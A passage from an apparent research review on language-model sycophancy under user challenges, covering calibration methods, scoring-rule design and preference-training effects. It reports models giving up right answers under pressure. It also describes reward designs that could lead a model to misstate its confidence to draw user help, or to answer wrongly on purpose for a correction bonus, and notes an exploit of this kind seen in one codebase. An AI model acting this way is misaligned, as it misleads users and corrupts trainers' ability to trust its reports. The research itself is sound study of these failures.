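MTCal keeps the language model frozen, so it corrects the confidence estimate without changing the model's answer or stated confidence. In one example, a model names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal gives this answer 65%. The estimate rises to 69% and then 75% as the model keeps its answer through two challenges. The model then switches to Henry of Grosmont, which is wrong, and the estimate drops to 44%. The drop warns a user who can see the estimate, but it doesn't prevent the model from giving in.

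MTCal also improved calibration more than it improved the Brier score. Over all turns on TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.20 for MTCal and 0.22 for sequence likelihood, so MTCal probably separates right answers from wrong ones only slightly better.

### Adjusting for the kind of user

An earlier method made the confidence estimate depend on how the user behaves. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, put a user's suggested answers into the prompt before the model had given any answer. They varied how often the suggestions were right and sometimes added the user's stated confidence, such as "I am about 80% sure I am correct."

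Brier Score Bias is the average Brier score without a suggestion minus the average with one, so a positive value means the confidence estimates improved with a suggestion. The bias was mostly positive, even when every suggestion was wrong and the models' accuracy fell. In conversation forecasting, a model predicts how an unfinished conversation will end. On this task, the bias for one confidence measure based on word probabilities was 0.10 when all the suggestions were wrong, 0.02 when a quarter were right and 0.13 when all were right.

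Murphy's decomposition suggests why a model's Brier score can improve while its answers get worse. The decomposition's accuracy term, a(1 − a), shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. If bad suggestions cut accuracy from 60% to 15%, the term falls from 0.24 to about 0.13. The researchers also refitted the estimates for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, and a model that reliably follows bad advice is easy to predict.

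The usual way to turn a raw confidence signal into a probability is Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds of being right. The researchers' method, SyRoUP, adds adjustments for the type of user:

log-odds of being right = β + α × signal + γ₁(user type) + γ₂(user type) × signal

SyRoUP distinguishes four types of user: those who make no suggestion, those who make one without giving a confidence, those who claim low confidence and those who claim high confidence. It can therefore learn from data how much each type should affect the estimate. Bayes' rule similarly requires an objection rate for each kind of user.

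In Sicilia and colleagues' tests on conversation forecasting, ordinary Platt scaling of the word-probability measure did about 0.6% worse than always stating the average accuracy. SyRoUP did 5% better than that baseline when users' claimed confidence matched how often they were right, but only 0.2% better when it did not. The benefit was therefore clear only when the user's claim was informative, and even then most of the variation in correctness remained unexplained.

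### Feeding confidence back into the answer

MTCal and SyRoUP leave the model's answers alone, but a developer can use a confidence estimate to influence them. Zhang, Li and colleagues do this with ConfChat, which changes how the model chooses each word:

1. The model proposes its five most likely next tokens, and MTCal estimates a confidence for each.
2. Each token gets a score of 0.4 times its probability plus 0.6 times its confidence.
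3. From the second turn onwards, ConfChat adds the token's score from the first turn to its current score and picks the highest total.

Suppose the answer is a single token. At first, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.1, and MTCal's confidence is 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney. After a challenge, the probability is 0.3 for Canberra and 0.7 for Sydney, while MTCal's confidence is 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney. Ordinary word selection would now favour Sydney. Under ConfChat, Canberra scores 0.80 + 0.54 = 1.34 and Sydney 0.16 + 0.46 = 0.62, so the model keeps Canberra.

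ConfChat raised accuracy by an average of 1.3% at the first turn, and Llama's accuracy then stayed fairly stable under persuasion. ConfChat did better than a prompt reminding the model to be wary of users who might mislead it, but it requires access to the model's activations and slows down generation.

The method favours answers that looked good before the user challenged them, so it could also make a model resist a valid correction. The experiments did not test this, because none of the challenges contained evidence.

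A simpler method, Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG), adds the model's confidence to the conversation so the model can consider it when the user objects. CARG also beat the warning prompt on Llama, but it did not help a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Reasoning models under repeated challenges

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. They followed each right answer with eight challenges in random order, including doubt, insults, claims of expertise and wrong suggestions. On a measure of consistency that gives the most weight to early mistakes, eight of the nine scored better than GPT-4o, an older model not trained to reason.

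GPT-5.1 gave up 6% of its right answers at least once when challenged, DeepSeek-R1 40% and Claude 4.5 52%, though the models later returned to many of them. Claude 4.5 had the highest accuracy before the challenges, so knowing the answer did not ensure that a model would keep it. The study challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly.

With GPT-5.1, average accuracy across the challenges was 98.5% without CARG, 98.3% with it, and 98.9% with random confidence numbers inserted. Li and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models overconfident and that this makes CARG ineffective. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because accuracy was already so high that CARG had little room to improve it.

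The study's confidence measure also produces high scores because of how it is calculated. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens in the phrase "The correct answer: X", and four of the five are the same every time. If a model gives its chosen option a probability of 70% and the other four tokens 100%, its score is the fifth root of 0.7, or 93%. The average score was 93.5%, so scores of this size don't necessarily indicate overconfidence.

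There is better evidence that the confidence measure was uninformative. A right answer had only a 57% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one. The model changed 9.3% of the answers in the lowest-confidence third and 6.2% of those in the highest, a difference of about six answers.

A model's stated confidence does not reliably predict how firmly it holds its answers either. In *Certainty robustness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 coped well with "Are you sure?" but abandoned 93 of its 131 right answers when the user wrote "You are wrong!" GPT-5.2 abandoned only 30 right answers after "You are wrong!", fewer than after "Are you sure?" Each model also stated its confidence from 1 to 100, which was added to its score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Under this linear rule, a model that is right more than half the time does best by always saying 100.

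| Model | Accuracy before the challenge | Average confidence score | Score for always saying 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 39 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 43 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 69 | 69 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 scored higher than they would have by claiming certainty on every question, which is possible only if they stated higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Their confidence was therefore informative, but they still gave in when challenged. Gemini 3 Pro was the steadiest model and had the best score, which the researchers took as a sign of good calibration. But it would have received the same score for claiming certainty on every question, so its steadiness may have come with overconfidence.

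### Correcting the prior and correcting the update

Atwell and colleagues tested in BASIL whether correcting a model's confidence before the user speaks also corrects it afterwards. The tasks included predicting whether a negotiation would end in a deal. They asked the model for a probability, supplied evidence for the outcome, and asked again. In other versions, the prompt attributed a belief in the outcome to a named third party or to the user. They measured Bayesian error, the typical gap between the model's final probability and the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own starting probability and likelihoods.

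The first step, correcting the starting probabilities to match how often the outcomes occurred, increased the Bayesian error by itself. Suppose a model starts at 80% and moves to 67% after the ordinary user's objection, as Bayes' rule requires. If its 80% answers are right only 60% of the time, the corrected starting point implies a final confidence of 43%. Leaving the final figure at 67% creates a 24-point inconsistency.

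The researchers' solution was to apply the same correction to the final odds:

corrected final odds = stated final odds × (corrected starting odds ÷ stated starting odds)

In the example, this gives odds of 2 × (1.5 ÷ 4) = 0.75, or a probability of 43%. Across the models, this second method reduced the Bayesian error both with and without the user's opinion.

The correction did not make the models less sycophantic, however. It shifts the final log-odds by the same amount whether or not the user has given an opinion, so the opinion's effect stays the same. In log-odds, the user's opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.152 both before and after the correction, and GPT-4o mini by 0.398 before and 0.402 after. The gap between the stated and the Bayesian log-odds does not change either. The error in percentage points can still fall because a given gap in log-odds covers fewer points near 0% or 100%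 than near 50%.

Bayesian error can fall even when a model's reasoning has not improved. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had updated too little on the evidence, the user's opinion reduced its error by 0.091 because the pressure happened to push it in the right direction. The opinion increased its error by 0.032 when the model had already updated too far.

Changing the update itself required training. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B in two ways. BayesSFT used the model's 600 most consistent final probabilities as examples and trained it to give the same number whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. BayesDPO used pairs of final probabilities and trained the model to prefer the one closer to the value given by Bayes' rule. Neither method requires the correct answers. Both reduced the Bayesian error, but they differed in how they changed the amount an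 opinion shifted the model's probability. The table gives these shifts in log-odds, where a shift of 1.16 takes a probability from 50% to 76%.

| Model | User's opinion, one estimate | User's opinion, five samples | Third party's opinion, one estimate | Third party's opinion, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.16 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| BayesSFT | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
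| BayesDPO | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

BayesSFT reduced the extra weight the model gave to a user's opinion over a third party's, but largely by making the model follow third parties more. When the researchers sampled five estimates per question, the user's opinion moved the BayesSFT model further than it had moved the original model. BayesDPO reduced the user's influence by 40% with one estimate per question and by 32% with five. The BayesDPO result is the most encouraging of the BASIL results, but it comes from one very small model, and the users gave their opinion in the question and never disputed an answer.

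## What should be scored after the user disagrees?

The simplest way to reward a model for how it handles an objection is to continue the conversation during training and score the second reply by the same rule as the first. The accurate confidence for the second reply then depends on which answers the simulated user disputes.

### Scoring both turns

A training conversation with two scored turns has four steps:

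1. The model answers a question and states a confidence, q₁.
2. A simulated user challenges the answer.
3. The model answers again, keeping or changing its answer, and states a new confidence, q₂.
4. The trainer compares both answers with the reference answer and adds the two rewards.

With the RLCR reward (correctness minus the Brier penalty) for each turn, the total is

[c₁ − (c₁ − q₁)²] + [c₂ − (c₂ − q₂)²]

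where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. By step 3 the model can no longer change its first reward. Let p₂ be the probability that its second answer is right, given the question, the first answer, the user's message and anything the model has worked out since. The expected second reward is

p₂² − (q₂ − p₂)²

As with a single question, the model does best by giving the answer with the highest p₂ and stating p₂. Its best second reply therefore follows Bayes' rule, which gives 67% after the ordinary user's objection in the running example.

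The table shows how different second replies score after an uninformative objection, if Canberra has an 80% chance of being right and Sydney has a 20% chance.

| Second reply | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Canberra, 80% | 0.64 |
| Canberra, 67% | 0.62 |
| Canberra, 100% | 0.60 |
| Sydney, 20% | 0.04 |
| Sydney, 80% | −0.32 |

Switching to Sydney lowers the expected score by at least 0.60, while keeping Canberra but dropping confidence to 67% lowers it by only 0.018. A plain correctness reward would also discourage the switch, since it averages 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney. The Brier term adds a weak incentive to state the right confidence.

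A second score can also give the model a reason to recheck its work. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) defines information gain as the expected rise in payment when a forecaster replaces a prior forecast with a better-informed one, and warns that this gain may be too small to cover the cost of getting the information. If the model is 80% confident that Canberra is right, a recheck that settled the question would improve its expected Brier score by 0.16. If training also penalizes long replies, the recheck raises the expected reward only when the added penalty is smaller than that gain.

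### The mix of challenges

The probability p₂ is a frequency within the training conversations, so the trainer's choice of which answers to challenge determines what the model learns. If a challenge says nothing specific about the answer, then

odds after a challenge = odds before × (share of right answers challenged ÷ share of wrong answers challenged)

| Answers challenged in training | Right answers challenged | Wrong answers challenged | Best confidence after a challenge, starting from 80% |
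|---|---|---|---|
| Only right ones | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| As by the ordinary user | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong ones | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| As by the expert | 10% | 70% | 36% |
| Only wrong ones | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fourth row is for a model that is right 80% of the time, so the trainer has to challenge wrong answers at four times the rate of right ones to challenge equal numbers of each.

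If the simulated user challenges only right answers, a challenge proves that the answer is right, so the model scores highest by keeping it and stating 100% confidence, however unsure it was before. Such a model would look perfectly calibrated in training, but after an objection it would be overconfident by 33 points with the ordinary user and by 64 points with the expert. A trainer could easily make this mistake, because challenging only right answers seems a natural way to teach resistance. Li and colleagues built their test of reasoning models that way.

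A more realistic mix can also teach the wrong response to some users. If a model trains only with the ordinary user and then encounters the indiscriminate one, it reports 67% where 80% is warranted and loses the 0.018 from the first table. An evaluator would need about 144 challenged answers for the better report's advantage to reach twice its standard error.

Including both users in training helps only if the model learns to tell them apart. Suppose each makes up half of the training conversations and their wording differs. A model that ignores the wording does best by stating 74% after any objection. If it learned to state 67% to one user and 80% to the other, its expected Brier score would improve by only 0.004 per challenged answer. Training might never pick up such a small signal, especially when the reward differs far more between right and wrong answers in the same batch.

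Training should also include conversations in which the user doesn't object. When the ordinary user accepts the answer, the model's confidence should rise from 80% to 87.5%, and it can learn this only if the trainer sometimes asks for its confidence again after a neutral message.

### Paying only for improvement

An alternative is to pay the model for how much its second report improves on its first. Economists use a scheme of this kind to combine forecasts from several people. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proposed that anyone may replace the current forecast, and that each forecaster receives the score of the new report minus the score of the one it replaced:

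payment for report t = s(qₜ) − s(qₜ₋₁)

Here s is any proper score, with higher values better. A forecaster can't change the earlier report's score, so subtracting that score doesn't change the incentive to be honest. Suppose the current forecast is 80% and a second forecaster believes 67%. Under the Brier rule, a second forecaster who replaces 80% with 67% loses 0.07 if the answer is right and gains 0.20 if it is wrong, and so expects to gain 0.018 on average. Someone who agrees with the current forecast expects to gain nothing by changing it.

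When the payments are added up, every score except the first and last cancels:

[s(q₁) − s(q₀)] + [s(q₂) − s(q₁)] = s(q₂) − s(q₀)

Hanson considers this an advantage, because the sponsor of a forecasting market pays no more for a thousand reports than for one. But in training, the same model makes both reports, so the total doesn't include the score of its first confidence, and the model isn't rewarded for making that confidence accurate.

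Rewarding only the second step is worse, because s(q₂) − s(q₁) is largest when the first report is bad. A model that believes a claim is 80% likely, and reports 80% both before and after an empty objection, gets no reward. If it first reports 0% and then 80%, its expected Brier penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.16, so it gets an expected reward of 0.64 for correcting a deliberate error.

A bonus for improvement is safe if it is small enough. Adding b times the improvement to the two ordinary scores gives

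s(q₁) + s(q₂) + b[s(q₂) − s(q₁)] = (1 − b)s(q₁) + (1 + b)s(q₂)

The first report keeps a positive weight as long as b is below 1.

SCoRe, a 2024 method for training models to correct themselves, uses a bonus of this kind with b = 10, applied to correctness rather than confidence. Its second training stage therefore gives a reward of 11 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers. An earlier stage and penalties for drifting from the original model are meant to keep the first answer from getting worse. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained two models this way. First-answer accuracy still rose, from 53% to 55% for Qwen3-8B and from 27% to 33% for Gemma-2 9B, but their other training methods brought Gemma to about 37%. The incentive would be expected to cause such a shortfall, but SCoRe's results also varied widely between runs.

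### When the first report affects the second turn

Adding the two scores keeps the first report honest only if that report does not affect what happens next, but in a real conversation it often does. For example, a user may be more likely to look up the answer and share it after hearing "I'm 60% sure" than after hearing "I'm certain."

Suppose the user supplies the right answer with probability 1 − q₁ and otherwise says nothing useful. A model that recognizes the right answer earns 1 on the second turn if the user supplies it, and p² if not. Its expected total is

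p² − (q₁ − p)² + (1 − q₁) + q₁p²

which is highest at q₁ = p − (1 − p²) ÷ 2. A model that believes 80% should therefore say 62%. Understating its confidence costs a little on the first turn and gains more on the second by drawing help from the user.

The trainer can remove this incentive by letting the second reward reinforce only the second reply. Alternatively, the trainer can hide the model's confidence from the simulated user who writes the challenge, although the model's answer can still influence what that user says. *Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) distinguishes situations where a person's actions don't affect the information that arrives next, where they change its quality, and where they change how likely each outcome is. Training with scripted challenges is in the first situation, but deployment is in the second when users help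 hesitant models.

Even when the first report has no such influence, scoring both turns doesn't reveal how much the forecaster expected to learn between them. Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, consider a student who estimates the chance of passing a test before taking it and again afterwards. Quadratic scores, which work like the Brier rule, give the student an incentive to report both estimates honestly. But two students could both say 80% before the test, even if one expects to know the result on leaving the room and the other expects to be no surer than before.

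The two students differ in what they expect to earn. If a student who starts at probability p has a chance α of learning the result and otherwise learns nothing, the expected second score is

1 − (1 − α)p(1 − p)

For p = 0.8 this runs from 0.84, if the student expects to learn nothing, to 1. Chambers and Lambert use the difference to make students reveal α:

1. Before the test, the student states p and α.
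2. After the test, the student states a new probability of having passed.
3. Once the result is known, the experimenter draws a number B at random between 0 and 1.
4. The experimenter pays B in place of the second score if B is higher than the expected second score that the student's first statement implies.

A student who misstates α risks receiving the worse of the two payments. The same method could distinguish a language model's 80% estimate that it would revise after hearing a good argument from one based on a thorough check.

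Rewarding a model for correctly predicting how confident it will be after a challenge gives it a reason to misreport its later confidence. Chambers and Lambert show that this kind of reward fails because a person can make the forecast come true by changing the later report. Suppose a model predicts that it will stay at 80%, but the user's objection moves its belief to 67%. If its score subtracts both the Brier penalty and the squared distance between its forecast and its later report, it does best to report the midpoint, about 73%. Any reward for keeping the two confidence reports close together also teaches the model to move too little.

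### Balanced persuasion

None of the nearest published experiments uses this two-turn confidence reward. The three below score answers, verdicts or positions rather than stated confidence. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues trained a model's probabilities to be consistent with Bayes' rule, not to match the outcome.

The earliest of the three, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn the models wrote several alternative replies, which gave a tree of possible conversations. A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies.

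Most of these pairs trained a model to resist a wrong answer, so the researchers discarded some of them to leave equal numbers of pairs for resisting and accepting. They also trained models on only one kind of pair. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B. In the first two columns, another speaker argues for the opposite of the model's current answer. The last two columns come from a separate test with the message "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

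| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 65% | 56% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 44% | 43% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 73% | 73% |

Training only on resistance nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy after "Are you sure?", but partly because the model was already so inaccurate before the question. In some runs it had learned to refuse to answer. This model would have scored almost as well as the balanced one on a test that measured only the drop.

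Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether the balanced Llama-3.1-8B switched answers. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the rival answer predicted its choice with 96% accuracy, and how confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The best second reply requires a similar comparison of the two answers, but the reward did not cover the model's stated confidence.

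### Self-Disagreement

In November 2026, Abbasloo and Cheng published a method that trains a model to respond to arguments that it writes against itself. They call it Self-Disagreement. Each training conversation has three parts:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, whether or not it seems right. It sees the question and the answer but not the reference.
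3. The model returns to its first role, rules on whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives a final answer.

Training reinforces only the first and third parts, so the model has no incentive to write weak objections. The researchers chose 476 questions that the original model got right between 5% and 60% of the time. The reward adds up the following:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The first answer is right | +1 |
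| The final answer is right | +1, or +2 if the first and opposing answers are both wrong |
| The ruling on the opposing answer is right | +0.4 |
| Capitulation: a right first answer becomes a wrong final one | −0.5 |
| Stubbornness: the opposing answer is right, but the first and final answers are wrong | −0.5 |

A reply with an unreadable first answer or ruling receives −0.75 in total, so the model can't avoid making a ruling.

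The equal penalties favour neither answer. Suppose the first answer has probability p of being right and the opposing one r. Keeping the first answer earns p − 0.5r on average for the final answer and penalties, and switching earns r − 0.5p. Keeping is better when p is greater than r, as it would be with no penalties. Raising the stubbornness penalty to 2 would make switching better whenever r is more than half of p. When Abbasloo and Cheng tried this, the model kept right answers 5.3 points less often and accepted corrections 6.5 points more often, so the average of the two hardly changed.

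A model can't raise its score by answering wrongly on purpose and fixing the mistake later, even though correcting two wrong answers earns double credit. Giving the right answer both times scores 2. A deliberate error followed by the right answer also scores 2 if the opposing answer is wrong, but only 1 if the opposing answer is right. Abbasloo and Cheng report that they have seen this exploit in their codebase, but first-answer accuracy did not fall in the runs they compared.

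In the main test, each model answered 327 questions and then faced arguments from 17 sources, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol. Below, "kept" means that the model ended on the right answer when it had started right and its opponent was wrong. "Accepted" means that it ended on the right answer when it had started wrong and its opponent was right.

| Model | Training | Kept right answers | Accepted corrections | Final accuracy |
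|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53% | 84% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy only | 50% | 84% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 49% | 86% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 89% | 53% | 76% |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 25% | 93% | 52% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Accuracy only | 21% | 93% | 51% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 90% | 55% | 67% |

Both original models accepted most arguments, good or bad. Training on accuracy alone did not help. In one such run, Qwen3-8B's first-answer accuracy rose from 68% to 71%, but the share of correct answers it gave up when challenged also rose, from 32% to 39%.

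### Better judgement or just more resistance?

Self-Disagreement made the models much less willing to accept corrections, so part of the gain could come from keeping their answers more often, regardless of the argument. The original Qwen3-8B was right in about 71% of the test cases where exactly one side was right, so the test rewards resistance.

To separate the two effects, Abbasloo and Cheng gave the original and trained models the same first answers and opposing arguments. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average of the two rates from 69% to 74%, and Gemma's from 59% to 76%. They also biased the original models towards keeping their answers until those models switched as rarely as the trained ones. The trained models still scored 7 to 18 points higher on that average, so Self-Disagreement improved the models' judgement as well as their resistance. Instructions did not achieve the same thing,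 as the original Qwen3-8B still kept only 60% of its right answers when told to change its answer only if the opposition proved it wrong "beyond doubt".

For Qwen3-8B, better judgement doesn't always make up for being less willing to yield. On identical exchanges, training raised the rate of keeping right answers by 36 points and lowered the rate of accepting corrections by 26 points. The trained model therefore does better only if it is right in more than about 42% of disagreements. It would be right in only 36% of disagreements with the expert from the running example. If that expert names the right answer whenever the model is wrong, these rates imply a final accuracy of 70% for the trained model and 73% for the original.

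The Gemma results include a real case of this. Training lowered final accuracy from 76% to 72% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest challenger Gemma faced, but raised it against every other challenger.

Further controls show which parts of the method matter. For Qwen3-8B, the first column below gives the gain in final accuracy across nine public benchmarks, and the second gives the share of all test items on which the model abandoned a correct answer in response to its own objection.

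| Version | Gain on benchmarks | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 10.3% |
| Full method | 5.9 points | 1.0% |
| Larger model writes the objections | 5.1 points | – |
| Every objection is the same vague passage | 2.7 points | – |
| Ruling required but not rewarded | – | 2.9% |
| Objections present, only the first answer rewarded | – | 14.0% |
| Model reviews its own answer, with no objection | 0.8 points | 15.0% |

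Rewarding the answer after the challenge made the largest difference. Exposing the model to objections without that reward did not reduce capitulation. The vague passage criticized the solution's rigour without naming a fault or another answer. The model saw it after every answer, so it carried no information and was best ignored. Training against it still produced nearly half of the full gain, but the model needed objections with content to learn to judge an argument.

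The persuasion-balanced training of 2024 does not seem to carry over to such arguments. Abbasloo and Cheng tested the Llama-3.1-8B model released by that project with objections from two outside models. The trained model kept right answers 15 points more often than the original Llama, but it also accepted corrections 15 points less often. On these multi-step problems, it was more resistant to objections but no better at judging which ones were right. The two projects used different training data, so the result compares the released models and not the methods.

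The ruling is the part of Self-Disagreement closest to a confidence report. In training, the model judged the opposing answer correct 41.8% of the time, and that answer was actually correct 39.5% of the time. On a held-out set, the figures were 62.0% and 60.4%. The rulings were therefore accurate on average, but a yes-or-no ruling does not distinguish a 51% belief from a 99% one. A trainer could instead ask for a probability and score it with the Brier rule. Self-Disagreement uses GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation, which can push stated probabilities towards 0 or 100%, so the trainer would also have to remove that division.

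Every challenge in these experiments was an argument written by a language model, and the test prompt asked for a ruling before the final answer. Ordinary users don't argue like a language model or ask for a ruling, and some repeat themselves or get annoyed. However, the gain lasted through three rounds of new objections. After training, Qwen3-8B was right in all three rounds on 70% of the questions, up from 50%.

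### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

Mohsin and colleagues applied pressure without an argument, and rewarded a model for ignoring the pressure while following the evidence. For each of 800 questions, they wrote an opinion and two passages of evidence, one for the opinion and one against it. The model responded to each passage first without pressure, then again after a user asserted the opinion with one of three levels of claimed authority. The user asserted the same opinion whichever passage the model had received, so the assertion carried no information about which side the evidence supported.

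A separate classifier compares the model's new response with its unpressured response to the same passage, and estimates the probability that one text implies or contradicts the other. The reward combines five terms:

- **Pressure resistance** is higher when the new response does not contradict the unpressured one.
- **Context fidelity** is higher when the unpressured response implies the new one.
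- **Position consistency** applies only when the evidence opposes the user, and rewards the model for actively taking the side of the evidence.
- **The agreement penalty** lowers the reward for hedging and for endorsing the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness** applies only to mathematics and physics.

The third and fourth terms are there because a vague response could satisfy the first without taking a position. The fifth uses the same formula as the second, so on factual questions it only gives that formula more weight. As a result, the reward also never uses an independent reference answer. If the model's unpressured response is wrong, the reward encourages the model to stay wrong.

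Mohsin and colleagues tested the effect of each reward term on Llama-3.1-8B by removing one at a time. Removing the pressure resistance term made the model's responses drift about five times as far between low and high pressure, but they still differed almost as much between opposing passages. Removing the position consistency term reduced the difference between opposing passages by about 40% and barely changed the drift under pressure. So pressure independence and evidence responsiveness seem to need separate rewards.

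The gains were modest because the models already rarely gave in to this kind of pressure. Across seven models, the share of pressured responses that kept the original position rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. Training had a larger effect on a form of pressure it had not included. When a prompt suggested a wrong answer before the model had responded, the sycophancy rate fell by about 16 percentage points in each of five models, though it stayed above 50%. After "Are you sure?", the rate fell by at most 4 points, from 6% or less.

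This reward could also work against calibrated confidence. The agreement penalty uses a list of hedging phrases, so a response that expresses reduced confidence may trigger it even when the reduction is warranted. Because the simulated user's authority never predicts which side is right, the training also doesn't reward the model for giving a real expert more weight than anyone else.

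## What happens when the reward or the grader favours the user's view?

A two-turn reward that compares each answer with a reference answer does not depend on the user's reaction. But most chat assistants are also trained on human preferences, where the score depends on how much someone liked the response. If people like agreement, that training rewards it, and a scoring rule added to the same reward competes with that incentive.

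### How preference training can reward agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases agreement with false claims. (They are a different team from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, whose work on updating appeared earlier.)

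Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time labellers prefer a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects them. To reproduce this rate, the reward model has to score the agreeing response higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41.

The language model then trains to raise its reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

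new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the optimization. If the model originally agreed with the false belief 30% of the time, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 and raises the rate to 39%. With β = 5, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times over, and the rate reaches 76%. A mild preference among labellers can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees.

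The size of the shift depends on how often the original model agreed, since training has little to amplify if the model almost never endorsed the false belief. The direction depends on the average log-odds of the labellers' preferences, which can differ from the majority preference. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine tenths of the comparisons, but prefer an especially good correction 99% of the time in the remaining tenth. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so weak optimization makes the model agree less. Strong optimization gives more weight to extreme rewards, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores could reverse the direction.

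Labellers may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias from shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. This is the case when a user disputes an answer and then rates the reply.

To test how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or questioned a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with public reward models. Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them, and slightly more often when the user asked "Are you sure?" Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored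 higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing responses ÷ the same average over correcting ones)

or zero if that is negative. In the 60% example, λ is 0.41 and agreement returns to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that avoid an increase, this one stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty only restores the original rate of agreement. It also requires the trainer to know which claims are false, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from accepting valid corrections.

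### Where capitulation appears in training

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should show little of it before that training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of models from five families. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. Others had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example responses, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

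The researchers measured two quantities in log-odds. The gap is how strongly the model favours its own answer over the user's suggestion, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that preference. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Training after the base stage made the gap two to twenty times larger, so a released model can switch less often without giving the user's claim any less weight. The larger gap also makes the model's wrong answers harder to correct.

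Every base model already deferred to claims placed in the prompt. Base models and the released models trained from them deferred to sources in almost the same order, with a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong. Part of this deference was just priming, since "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

Giving up an answer in conversation, by contrast, appeared at the SFT stage. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their right answers. The released models dropped more than half of the right answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu-3 family, the SFT version gave up right answers most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo-2 the rate rose at every stage.

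Yao and colleagues argue that accounts like Shapira's start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so they describe how the behaviour grows but not where it begins. Yao and colleagues measured only single-letter answers from models with seven to eight billion parameters, and models that reason before answering may behave differently.

Two other studies measured how often models gave up right answers before and after preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used mathematical and medical questions and increasingly strong rebuttals. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions and short objections such as "That's wrong! Try again."

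| Study | Model | Right answers given up after SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | SmolLM3 3B | 53% | 48% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | 51% | 45% |
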